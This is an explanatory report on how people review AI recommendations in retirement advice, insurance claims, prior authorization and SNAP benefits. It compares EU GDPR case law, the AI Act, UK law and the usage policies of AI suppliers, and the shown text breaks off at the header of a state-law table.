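# Human oversight of AI advice on retirement, benefits and insurance decisions

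## The decisions, the AI's part and the person's part

Human oversight of AI advice means keeping a person responsible for a decision that software has helped to make. It is important in decisions about income and care, such as when to retire, how to invest, whether an insurer pays for a treatment or a repair, and who gets public benefits. Software now does part of the work that advisers, claims doctors and caseworkers used to do alone. A recommendation is what the system proposes in one case, such as "refuse this claim" or "buy this annuity" (a contract that pays a regular income, often for life), and the reviewer is the person who checks it. Companies and governments often respond to worries about these systems by promising to keep a human in the loop, but how much this helps depends on who that person is and what information they see.

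### A retirement, an injection and a food-aid application

Cohen (2026), in *AI told this client when to retire. Mission Wealth's advisors disagreed*, reports on clients of a California advisory firm who ask a chatbot whether they can afford to retire. The firm's president, Dannell Stuart, described one client who typed in what seemed to be the basic assumptions. The chatbot returned a Monte Carlo probability of success, meaning the share of simulated futures, each with different market returns, in which the savings last. The result suggested that the client could stop working. An adviser then ran the same information through the firm's planning software, which showed the money running out. Stuart did not explain which assumption or calculation made the difference, and the firm has fees to justify, so the story is weak evidence about how often chatbots get this wrong. It does show a clear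 division of roles, in which the client supplies the data and decides whether to resign, and the AI supplies a probability.

The second case comes from Medicare, the US federal health insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in rural Oklahoma. For several years he has driven two and a half hours each quarter to get a spinal injection for back pain. On a trip in February 2026, he learned that he now needed prior authorization, an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. He went back about a month later for the injection, which brought his total driving time to ten hours. The clinic then wanted him to make a third visit to fill in a form, and he has not gone.

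Curry's injection is one of 13 services in a pilot program called WISeR, which began in six states in January 2026. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that private technology companies review requests for these services and that the Medicare agency invited the companies to use AI. A doctor's office sends the request and supporting records, the company's tools help sort the request, and the company approves or denies it. The program's rules require a human clinician to review every denial.

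In Michigan, families apply to the state for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food-aid program. The state's software, MiCARA, flags possible errors or inconsistencies in the case file before the department approves the case. In Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the department's chief operating officer, David Knezek, says the purpose is for staff to go through cases line by line before the money goes out. An eligibility specialist makes the decision. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that the system carried out 17,500 of these reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per case reviewed. Officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case with nothing wrong.

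### Advice and adjudication

A person seeking advice about retirement makes the final choice, perhaps with an adviser's help, and can ignore any advice they receive. An institution decides benefits and insurance cases. The affected person can supply documents beforehand and complain afterwards, but takes no part in making the decision.

"The human in the loop" refers to different people with different interests. In advice it is the client, or an adviser whom the client pays and who often owes the client a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest and with care. In adjudication it is someone who works for the organization that must pay if the request is approved, or for its contractor. The WISeR companies' pay depends on requests that did not lead to a paid claim, though a company loses its payment for a case when the patient wins on appeal. This doesn't mean that a clinician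 at one of these companies acts in bad faith, but a client and a claims reviewer have different reasons to look for a mistake. The client has a strong reason to find one but may lack the knowledge, which is why the client asked a chatbot, while the clinician has the knowledge but works under an employer's targets.

The two situations sometimes overlap. Some clients authorize an adviser to trade without asking them each time, so the adviser makes those decisions. Advisers can also use AI themselves. Mission Wealth's staff use a business version of ChatGPT to read account statements and analyze portfolios and tax scenarios. A client who has never used a chatbot may still be acting on AI output that only the adviser is in a position to check.

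### When the person comes in

A human in the loop must approve, change or reject an AI recommendation before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system while it acts by itself, and can step in. In a third arrangement, the system's result takes effect and a person reviews it only if the affected person complains.

One organization can use all of these at once. The best evidence on insurers comes from NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a staff report of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body through which US state insurance regulators coordinate. One insurer told the regulators that it built its prior authorization model to approve a request automatically or pass it to a human, and never to refuse one, so a human is in the loop for every refusal but not for automatic approvals. Another insurer described tools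 that monitor its human reviewers by timing their decisions, to detect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Reviewing decisions only after a complaint takes the institution little work because most people never complain. It also requires a way for people to complain. In the survey, 24 of 84 insurers reported a process for applicants to contest an adverse underwriting decision (underwriting is deciding whether and on what terms to insure someone), and 19 kept a log of such disputes. The low figure probably overstates the problem, because federal law bars most health insurers from turning applicants away over their health, so many of the other 60 may have had no such decisions to contest.

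These terms describe where a person stands in the sequence, not how good the check is, so someone who clicks "approve" on a file every few seconds is still in the loop. Meaningful review is stricter and requires a reviewer with the competence, information, time and authority to reach a different result. Some laws set tests of this kind, but many companies promise human review without specifying whether it would meet them.

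### What the reviewer has to check

The word "AI" covers systems that require quite different work from a reviewer. The simplest is fixed-rule software, which is not AI by most definitions. It applies conditions that someone wrote in advance, such as an income limit for households. NAIC left fixed scorecards and scripted phone menus out of its survey for this reason, and counted only systems that find patterns nobody programmed into them. With fixed-rule software, a reviewer can check whether the rule matches the law and whether the income figure is right. A wrong rule produces the same error in every similar case, so finding it once can lead to corrections in thousands of files.

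A statistical score is harder to dispute. Nevada uses software that gives possible errors in SNAP cases a risk score, so that workers can start with the cases most likely to contain mistakes. A high score means only that a case resembles earlier cases that had errors, so the caseworker still has to check the file for an error. Somebody also has to check across many cases how often high scores turn out to be right, because a single case can't show that.

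Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text. Insurers in the NAIC survey use AI to pull information from scanned clinical records, and some were exploring summaries of clinical notes. A summary can be fluent and accurate but omit the one test result that would have justified the treatment, so the reviewer has to compare it with the original record, which uses up some of the time the summary saved. In retirement planning, a chatbot can run a real simulation or produce a sentence that resembles the result of one, and a client who sees only a percentage cannot tell which happened.

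Agents carry out steps themselves. *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* (Kreidler, 2026) describes a California health plan that uses an AI program to schedule appointments and remind members to complete their paperwork for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The plan says the program can do the work of 40 employees at a fraction of the cost. The program makes no recommendations for a person to approve, so a reviewer would need a log of both what it did and what it failed to do. A member who never got a reminder may lose coverage even though there was no decision for a reviewer to stop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. An agent can run all four steps together, and a person who controls the decision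 may have no control over its execution.

Real products mix these types. MiCARA, for example, combines AI with rule-based indicators, so a Michigan specialist looking at a flag needs to know whether the AI or a rule produced it.

### Wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals

An adverse decision refuses, reduces or ends something that a person asked for or was receiving. If the person was entitled to it, the decision is a wrongful refusal. The opposite error is a wrongful approval, in which the institution pays for something it should not have. A stricter system tends to refuse more requests, both valid and invalid, and a more lenient one tends to approve more of both. Only better information or better judgment reduces both errors at once.

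A wrongful refusal leaves the patient in pain or in worse health, and gives the patient's doctor more paperwork. The insurer pays for a wrongful approval, and through it so do other policyholders or taxpayers. Patients can lose from wrongful approvals too, since an unnecessary procedure has risks, and the government gives this as one of its reasons for WISeR. KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing from the Kansas legislature's research staff, cites studies suggesting that prior authorization can cut costs without harming quality, but also lists delayed care and declines in health among the harms.

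SNAP's national payment error rate, which was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, counts payments that were too high or too low. Officials measure wrongful denials separately. Under the tax and spending law that President Trump signed in 2025, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to cover 5, 10 or 15% of benefit costs, which the federal government used to pay in full. Based on 2025 rates, 35 states could owe money. A state could therefore lower its error rate and the amount it owes while wrongly denying food aid to eligible families. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan raises this concern in Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), warning of incentives to deny benefits in error. The incentive is real, but it doesn't show that Michigan has acted on it, and underpayments do count against the state.

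Agencies deny some applications without deciding whether the applicant is eligible. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, one in three applicants is denied because they did not get through the process. An AI system that flags more files for extra documents could increase these denials even if every flag were defensible.

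Advice can be wrong in the same two ways, but here both errors mainly harm one person. A client who is wrongly told they can retire may run out of money at 85. One who is wrongly told they can't may work for years without needing to, and will probably never find out that the advice was wrong.

How much an error matters depends partly on its size relative to the person's income, whether they depend on the money, and whether the harm can be undone. A few hundred dollars is a nuisance to a household with savings but most of the month's groceries for a family on SNAP. Someone with no other income cannot wait out an appeal, even one they are sure to win. A state can pay back a missed benefit, but a patient cannot recover the months in which treatment would have worked, and a retired worker may not get the old job back. In February 2025, a federal court in Minnesota let patients proceed with a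 lawsuit over UnitedHealthcare's alleged use of an AI model to refuse care. The court did not require them to finish the Medicare appeals process first, because of the potential for irreparable harm. When harm cannot be undone, review after a complaint can come too late to help.

### How widely institutions and individuals use AI

NAIC (2025) reports that 78 of 93 US health insurers surveyed (84%) use AI or machine learning. The companies, most of them large, answered regulators in 16 states between November 2024 and January 2025. The figure covers everything from marketing to fraud detection, so it is weak evidence of who decides claims. The answers from the 76 companies that sell individual policies are more informative.

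| Task | Using, planning or exploring AI | Already in production |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing prior authorizations for approval | 52 | 29 |
| Reviewing prior authorizations for denial | 9 | 4 |
| Determining whether a treatment needs prior authorization | 26 | 7 |
| Determining eligibility for benefits | 20 | 10 |

Insurers were far more willing to let AI help approve than help deny. NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) gives 29% for prior authorization and 62% for claims adjudication. These are shares of the companies using or planning AI in each area, not of all insurers. The exact counts deserve some caution, because elsewhere the same report shows only 18 companies with AI in production for prior authorization across all their business.

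Regulators also asked what share of each company's algorithms ran with no human intervention. Of 84 companies, 54 answered none, another 27 put it at 5% or less, and two put it at 75%. A company with a low share could still process most of its cases without human intervention, because a single automated algorithm can handle them. One respondent called the question poorly worded and asked, "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?"

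The survey is almost two years old, and eight of the 15 companies without AI were already planning or exploring it, so current use is probably higher. The available figures for other kinds of insurance are even older, and they count insurers that are only interested in AI along with those that use it. These figures are 70% for home insurers and 88% for auto insurers (Hilton, *NAIC*), and 58% for life insurers (Hilton, 2023, *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested*).

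Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes growing use of AI in public benefits and reports advocates' warnings that there is little evidence of safeguards. Besides Michigan and Nevada, West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the software Nevada uses and expects it to be fully running by early 2027. Florida lawmakers have approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce SNAP errors.

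For financial advice, the main figure comes from a Gallup poll with the financial firm Edward Jones, which Morga (2026) dates to the spring of 2026. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, explains that 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI for it. News reports have given this as 18% of all US adults, but only three quarters of adults had sought guidance, so the share of all adults is 13 or 14%. The true share may be higher, because some of the 73% of guidance-seekers who did their own internet research will have read AI-written summaries in their search results without thinking of it as asking an AI.

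AI use is lowest among people in or nearest retirement, at 7% of baby boomers compared with about one in four millennials and Gen Z adults. About three in ten US adults have at least some confidence in AI's financial expertise, and 3% have a great deal. The difference by financial security matters more for oversight. Among guidance-seekers Gallup classed as financially stressed, 21% had used AI and 14% had worked with a professional adviser. Among the financially fulfilled, 15% had used AI and 60% had worked with an adviser. Financially stressed people have the least room for a mistake and are also the least likely to have a professional who might catch one.

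## What laws and AI suppliers require of the reviewer

Whether a professional looks at an AI recommendation depends partly on law and partly on AI suppliers' terms for their customers. Most of these rules call for some human involvement, but they differ on what the person has to do. The difference matters most in European data protection law, where a company avoids a set of restrictions if it can show that human involvement is real. This gives companies a reason to include a person in the process, so regulators have reason to check what that person actually does.

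### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Ending someone's welfare benefit has a legal effect, and refusing someone credit or insurance will usually be significant enough.

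An organization may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organization relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, and can give their side and contest the result. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. If the decision uses health data, the organization needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A health insurer that wants to refuse treatments automatically therefore can't rely on its contract with the patient alone.

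Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalized in February 2018, a company cannot avoid it by paying a clerk to click "confirm" on every result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, and a "token gesture" does not count. This is close to what this report calls meaningful review, although the guidelines set no minimum time for each case. The authorities also treat speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as automated decisions, so Article 22 can cover simple fixed-rule software as well as AI.

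### When a score is already the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on a subtler way around Article 22 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

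The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges were also worried that treating only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave applicants less protected, because only the lender would have to explain it, and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

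After *SCHUFA*, an employee's signature on a refusal does not settle whether a human made the decision, because what happens to people with low scores also matters. The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is therefore useful evidence in a dispute. But a rate near zero could mean either that reviewers defer to the score or that the score is very accurate, and the Court did not set a threshold for when a decision draws "strongly" on a score.

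The judgment was about credit, but its reasoning could extend to insurance. Suppose an outside company's software marks some treatments as unnecessary, and an insurer's doctors agree nearly every time. The software company might then be making automated decisions itself, with its own duties under Article 22, even if its contract calls the output advice.

### The explanation a person is owed

In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found the customer a poor risk. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court had to decide what that includes.

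The Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The formula alone is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that considers the details a trade secret must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

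The ruling is about what the customer learns, but a company that can tell a customer what would have changed the result can tell its own reviewer first. A reviewer who doesn't know whether the system relied on a missed payment, an old address or a low income has little to check the recommendation against.

Breaches of Article 22 can be expensive. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) connects the article to an €825 million fine for Uber. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) points out that Uber had built the system itself and still owed meaningful human involvement. An insurer that builds its own claims model is in the same position as one that buys a model, at least under this article.

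### Proposals to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The main change concerns the contract exception, under which a company can currently have trouble showing that automation is "necessary" if an employee could have made the same decision. Under the Commission's reasoning, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), that possibility would no longer prevent a company from automating. Customers could still demand human intervention afterwards, so the change would mostly affect whether anyone looks at a case before the result takes effect.

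EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi then welcomed a draft from the Council, which represents national governments, because the draft appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported a few days later that the European Parliament had no position yet and that the proposal had attracted more than 1,000 amendments. Negotiations cannot start until Parliament has a position. The original Article 22 and the two judgments apply until the two sides agree on a text and it takes effect.

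### What the AI Act requires a reviewer to be able to do

The GDPR regulates decisions about people, while the EU's AI Act regulates the systems behind them. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its strictest duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and deployers have to put some of the measures into practice. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people doing the overseeing must be able to:

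- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results. A benefits caseworker would need to know, for example, that a system performs badly on self-employed applicants.
- remain aware of automation bias. The Act names the problem directly and singles out systems that make recommendations for people to decide on.
- interpret the output correctly, and not read a risk score of 80, for example, as an 80% chance of fraud.
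- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers what the person overseeing a system must be able to do. It does not require a person to examine every recommendation, except for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match. An agency could therefore satisfy Article 14 with a human on the loop, but it would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

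Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to read the file, but the Act does not mention time. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and suspend its use if it appears to create a serious risk. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them, and tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

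In 2026, EU lawmakers softened a separate duty on all companies to train staff who work with AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that Article 26's more specific competence and training requirements still apply to deployers of high-risk systems.

### Which benefits, credit and insurance systems are high-risk

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, and Annex III of the Act lists the relevant uses. The list is narrower than many summaries suggest. For instance, its insurance entry covers only part of what insurers do, although the law firm Cooley gives "credit and insurance" as examples of high-risk uses.

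| Use of AI | In Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, for a public authority | Yes |
| Granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits and services | Yes |
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score | Yes, except to detect financial fraud |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance | Yes |
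| Pricing home or car insurance | No |
| Deciding claims at a private insurer | No |
| Giving investment or retirement advice | No |

The AI Act's benefits entries cover contractors who act on a public authority's behalf, so a European version of Medicare's WISeR pilot, which relies on private companies, would probably be high-risk. The insurance entry would not cover a private health insurer that used the same software to refuse the same injection, because that entry applies only to assessing risk and setting prices, not to deciding claims. The patient could still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR if nobody meaningfully reviewed the refusal.

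A listed use can also fall outside the high-risk rules if the system only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a later assessment, and so poses no significant risk. Software that sorts incoming documents by type might qualify. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses their data to evaluate or predict things about them, is never exempt. According to Cooley, the Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register the systems they exempt this way, but lawmakers kept a simpler version of the requirement.

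### The delay to December 2027

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems. Cooley says the main reason was that technical standards, which companies need in order to show that they comply, were late.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market before December 2, 2027 has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Cooley adds that a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system by the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without the new duties, as long as the design stays materially the same. A life insurer could therefore buy a pricing system in 2028 that never has to meet Article 14.

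Public authorities face a final deadline of August 2, 2030. Cooley presents this as an extension for all high-risk systems that public authorities use. Orrick mentions it alongside the rule on older systems, which fits the original Act, where the 2030 date limited how long public bodies could keep using systems that predate the rules. If the deadline covers only those older systems, a benefits system bought in 2028 must comply at once, while one bought in 2026 has until 2030.

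### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

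The new law states explicitly what the EU left to guidelines, that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". For most decisions, a lack of such involvement no longer makes automation unlawful, but the organization must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it, provide human intervention and allow them to contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for health and other sensitive data, so meaningful human involvement still matters a great deal to health insurers and disability benefits offices.

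The Act does not define "meaningful" in detail, although it requires organizations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count. The most detailed account comes from the country's data protection regulator, the ICO. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), uses ADM for automated decision-making and sets out what a person should do or have:

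- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects a person to be involved in every decision, so it does not accept spot checks as a substitute. If a reviewer checks one refusal in 20, the other 19 are still solely automated. Designing the system or entering the data it uses to decide does not count as involvement. Organizations should keep a record of how a person took part.

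The review also has to come before the organization applies the decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets customers' credit limits and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges it. The ICO treats these as solely automated decisions, even though review after a complaint can be one of the safeguards the law requires.

The draft is less demanding in other places. One example of meaningful involvement is a manager who reviews data from a clocking-in system and then issues a warning for lateness. The example leaves out whether the manager ever decides against a warning. In *SCHUFA*, by contrast, it was central that lenders almost always followed a low score. A British company could give its reviewers training, files and formal authority, satisfy most of the ICO's criteria, and still have reviewers who agree with the system every time.

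The draft also excludes systems merely applying a simple rule that a person set, on the grounds that the person made the decision. Its example of a shop deciding in advance which payment cards to accept is harmless, but in public benefits the same reasoning could exclude an automatic income cutoff, even a wrongly written one. The EU guidelines seem to reach further, judging by their speed camera example.

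All of this could still change. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the March 2026 text as a consultation draft that will inform a later statutory code on AI and automated decisions. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13, still listed the regulator's guidance on both subjects as forthcoming. As a reason for the work, the ICO's draft impact assessment of May 2026 cites evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026).

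### OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions

AI suppliers set their own conditions in contracts, and these can apply in countries and industries where no law requires human review. In the United States, for example, some state statutes require human review of certain health insurance refusals but don't cover many other decisions.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include insurance, medical matters, essential government services, and financial activities and credit. The previous version referred to high-stakes "decisions". The new one covers actions, decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. The broader wording suits agents, which might sell a client's investments or file a benefits form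 without anyone making a separate decision.

The policy doesn't define human review. It sets no qualifications for the reviewer and doesn't specify what they must see or whether they need the power to change the result. A clerk who glances at a list of refusals could arguably satisfy it. The policy also doesn't distinguish between approvals and refusals, so an insurer that automatically approves treatments, as some do, would appear to need a human reviewer for approvals that materially affect a patient's access to care.

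A separate OpenAI rule bars customers from building or offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a license, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The rule covers a company that sells an investment-advice app, but not someone who asks ChatGPT about their own savings, because that person isn't offering a tool to anyone. OpenAI can grant chosen partners exceptions to some of its restrictions, case by case.

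### Anthropic's qualified reviewer

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that took effect on November 12, 2026, requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" AI recommendations in listed high-risk areas before anyone delivers them as advice or uses them to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendations, training or experience in the field, and a license where the law requires one, and remains responsible for the result. The individual concerned must also be told that AI was involved.

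The insurance entry covers underwriting, pricing, claim outcomes, coverage decisions, prior authorization, medical necessity, and cancelling or refusing to renew a policy. It applies beyond life and health insurance, for example to a refused claim for a burst pipe, so it is considerably broader than Annex III. The public benefits entry covers decisions on eligibility and amounts, including suspension and termination. Another entry covers access to healthcare.

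The finance entry is narrower. It covers personal tax advice and personalized recommendations to buy, sell, hold or allocate money among specific investment products, such as funds or annuities. A chatbot is covered if it tells a client to move their savings into a particular annuity, but apparently not if it tells them they can afford to retire at 62, since that does not recommend a product. Yet retiring may be harder to reverse than buying a fund. The policy also leaves unclear how the review requirement works when a person asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for investment advice directly, with no company in between to supply a reviewer.

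The supplier's requirements don't apply to general information, to help with understanding a decision that a qualified person has already made, or to applying a fixed rule that requires no judgment from the model. They also don't apply to internal drafting, research, summarization and analysis, as long as the output isn't the final recommendation. An AI summary of a patient's records for a claims doctor therefore falls outside these rules, even if an omission in it leads to a refusal. The EU's reasoning in *SCHUFA* could address this gap, because it considers how heavily the final decision relies on an earlier output, whereas the supplier's rule depends more on what the output is for.

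Some decisions wholly in the person's favor are also exempt from human review. Anthropic can agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate, so a benefits agency might work under terms that applicants never see.

Anthropic's current usage policy applies the high-risk requirements to anyone who uses its products to make a high-risk recommendation. This closes a large gap left by Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which limited the requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. Under that update, a company that supplied recommendations to an insurer that then wrote to the patient itself could have argued that the requirements did not apply.

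### Google's rule on automated decisions

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (December 2024 version) bars automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision" in high-risk areas, such as healthcare, finance, insurance and social welfare. Because the rule is about harmful decisions, automatic approvals are less of a problem than under OpenAI's wording. However, "supervision" is weaker than "review", so a manager who monitors a system while it refuses claims might count as a supervisor without having read any of the files.

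### How a supplier would know

OpenAI and Anthropic both state that they monitor use of their products, and both can cut off customers who break the rules. Monitoring works reasonably well when the evidence is in the text that passes through the model, such as a request for help with a scam. A missing reviewer is much harder to detect. The supplier may see the claim file and the model's recommendation to refuse the claim, but any review happens later, in the insurer's own software. The supplier could therefore see the same traffic whether a doctor spends 20 minutes on each file or nobody opens any of them.

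Agents leave more evidence of whether a person reviewed the decision. If the same agent reaches a conclusion and sends the refusal letter three seconds later, the supplier may be able to see that nobody stepped in. The supplier might also see from the model's instructions that the process has no human step. A customer could hide this by having the model only produce a recommendation and ordinary software send the letter.

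Suppliers could ask for records of who reviewed each case, how long they took and what they changed, but neither policy requires customers to submit them routinely. Complaints from the public could help, but Anthropic's disclosure rule does not require a company to name the supplier or the model, so a patient who learns only that "AI was used" can't tell which supplier to contact. For now, these policies probably do more to assign responsibility after a failure than to prevent one, although a careful company's lawyers may take them seriously from the start.

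The table compares what each set of rules specifies. A dash means that the rule does not cover the point, even if another law or contract does.

| Rules | Competence | Information | Authority | Timing | Disclosure to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with EU guidelines and case law | Competent to change the decision | All relevant data | Can change the decision | Before the decision, or on request where an exception allows automation | That the decision is automated, and how the system reached the result |
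| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Necessary competence and training | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | Can disregard, override or reverse the output | While the system is in use, not necessarily in each case | That a high-risk system is in use |
| UK law, with draft guidance | Trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | The data and factors behind the decision | Discretion to alter the decision | In every case, before the decision applies | Information about significant decisions that are solely automated |
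| OpenAI, November 2026 | Licensed professional for licensed advice, otherwise — | — | — | — | — |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Training or experience, and a license where the law requires one | — | Can change the output | Before delivery of the advice or use of the decision | That AI was used, but not whose |
| Google, December 2024 | — | — | — | — | — |

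## Which cases reach a person

Reviewers can correct only the cases they see, and in most of these systems software selects those cases. A company can therefore employ careful, well-qualified reviewers and still leave most of its decisions unchecked. The resulting harm depends on which cases are left out.

### From score to appeal

A case often begins with software estimating the chance that a claim is valid, for example 97%. The software pays every claim that scores above a threshold the company sets, such as 95%, and refers the others to a reviewer, who approves them, refuses them or asks for more documents. After a refusal, the company sends the claimant a notice with its reasons, and the claimant can appeal.

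The threshold is a business decision. If the company lowers it to 90%, it pays more claims immediately and needs fewer reviewers, but it also approves more invalid claims. If it raises the threshold without hiring anyone, reviewers get more files and have less time for each. The scores also have to be accurate. If only 85% of the claims that score 95% are valid, the company pays three times as many invalid claims at that score as it expected.

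Some systems have a second, lower threshold, below which the software refuses the claim by itself. Most of the laws described below are aimed at these automatic refusals.

Referral can burden a person even when the answer is eventually yes, because they wait longer and may have to find more documents. If a model refers one group of people more often than another, that group gets slower service even if the reviewers treat everyone alike, and a log of refusals wouldn't show the difference.

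### Accelerated life insurance underwriting

Life insurers traditionally asked many applicants for a medical exam with blood and urine samples. An underwriter then read the results and set a price, which could take weeks. In accelerated underwriting, the applicant answers health questions and lets the insurer collect data such as prescription records and driving history. The insurer then estimates the risk using a model, a set of rules or both. Applicants who look healthy get an offer without an exam, sometimes within minutes, if they are within the insurer's limits on age and amount of cover. The others go to an underwriter.

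A 35-year-old non-smoker with no prescriptions might get an offer the same day. A 52-year-old who takes a blood thinner would probably go to an underwriter, because the pharmacy record doesn't show whether the prescription is for a minor past problem or serious heart disease. The underwriter can ask for the doctor's notes and may still offer a good price.

Insurers commonly check the automatic approvals in two ways. They can send a random sample of applicants who qualified for a quick offer through the full exam, or they can get medical records for some customers after the policy starts. Both checks show how often the model is wrong across many applicants, but neither puts a person in the loop for an individual approval, so there is at most a human on the loop.

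Applicants who are approved automatically can also end up paying more than they need to. Life insurers sort applicants into price classes, and someone automatically offered a mid-priced class might have qualified for a cheaper one by taking a medical exam. Those who accept the automatic offer will probably never find out whether they could have paid less.

### Why approvals and refusals get different treatment

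Many insurers and lawmakers let software approve a request by itself but require a person to make or check any adverse decision. The main reason is that wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals harm different parties. An insurer that approves too much loses its own money at first, and it can raise the approval threshold whenever it likes. A patient who is wrongly refused has no control over the system and may lose time that matters medically. Most requests are valid, so the rule also keeps most of the speed of automation for people who want a quick answer.

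Federal rules already require human review of some denials in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many Medicare patients choose. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity, and that plans can't decide medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. KFF adds that many insurers voluntarily promised in 2025 to have a medical professional check each prior authorization denial made on clinical grounds. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) notes that many states have since copied the Medicare Advantage rules into their own law.

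### What the state laws ask of the reviewer

California's law, SB 1120, has been in force since January 2025 and became a model for several others. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven more states that passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026. The table compares them.

| State | In force from | What the reviewer must be or do | Other duties on the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
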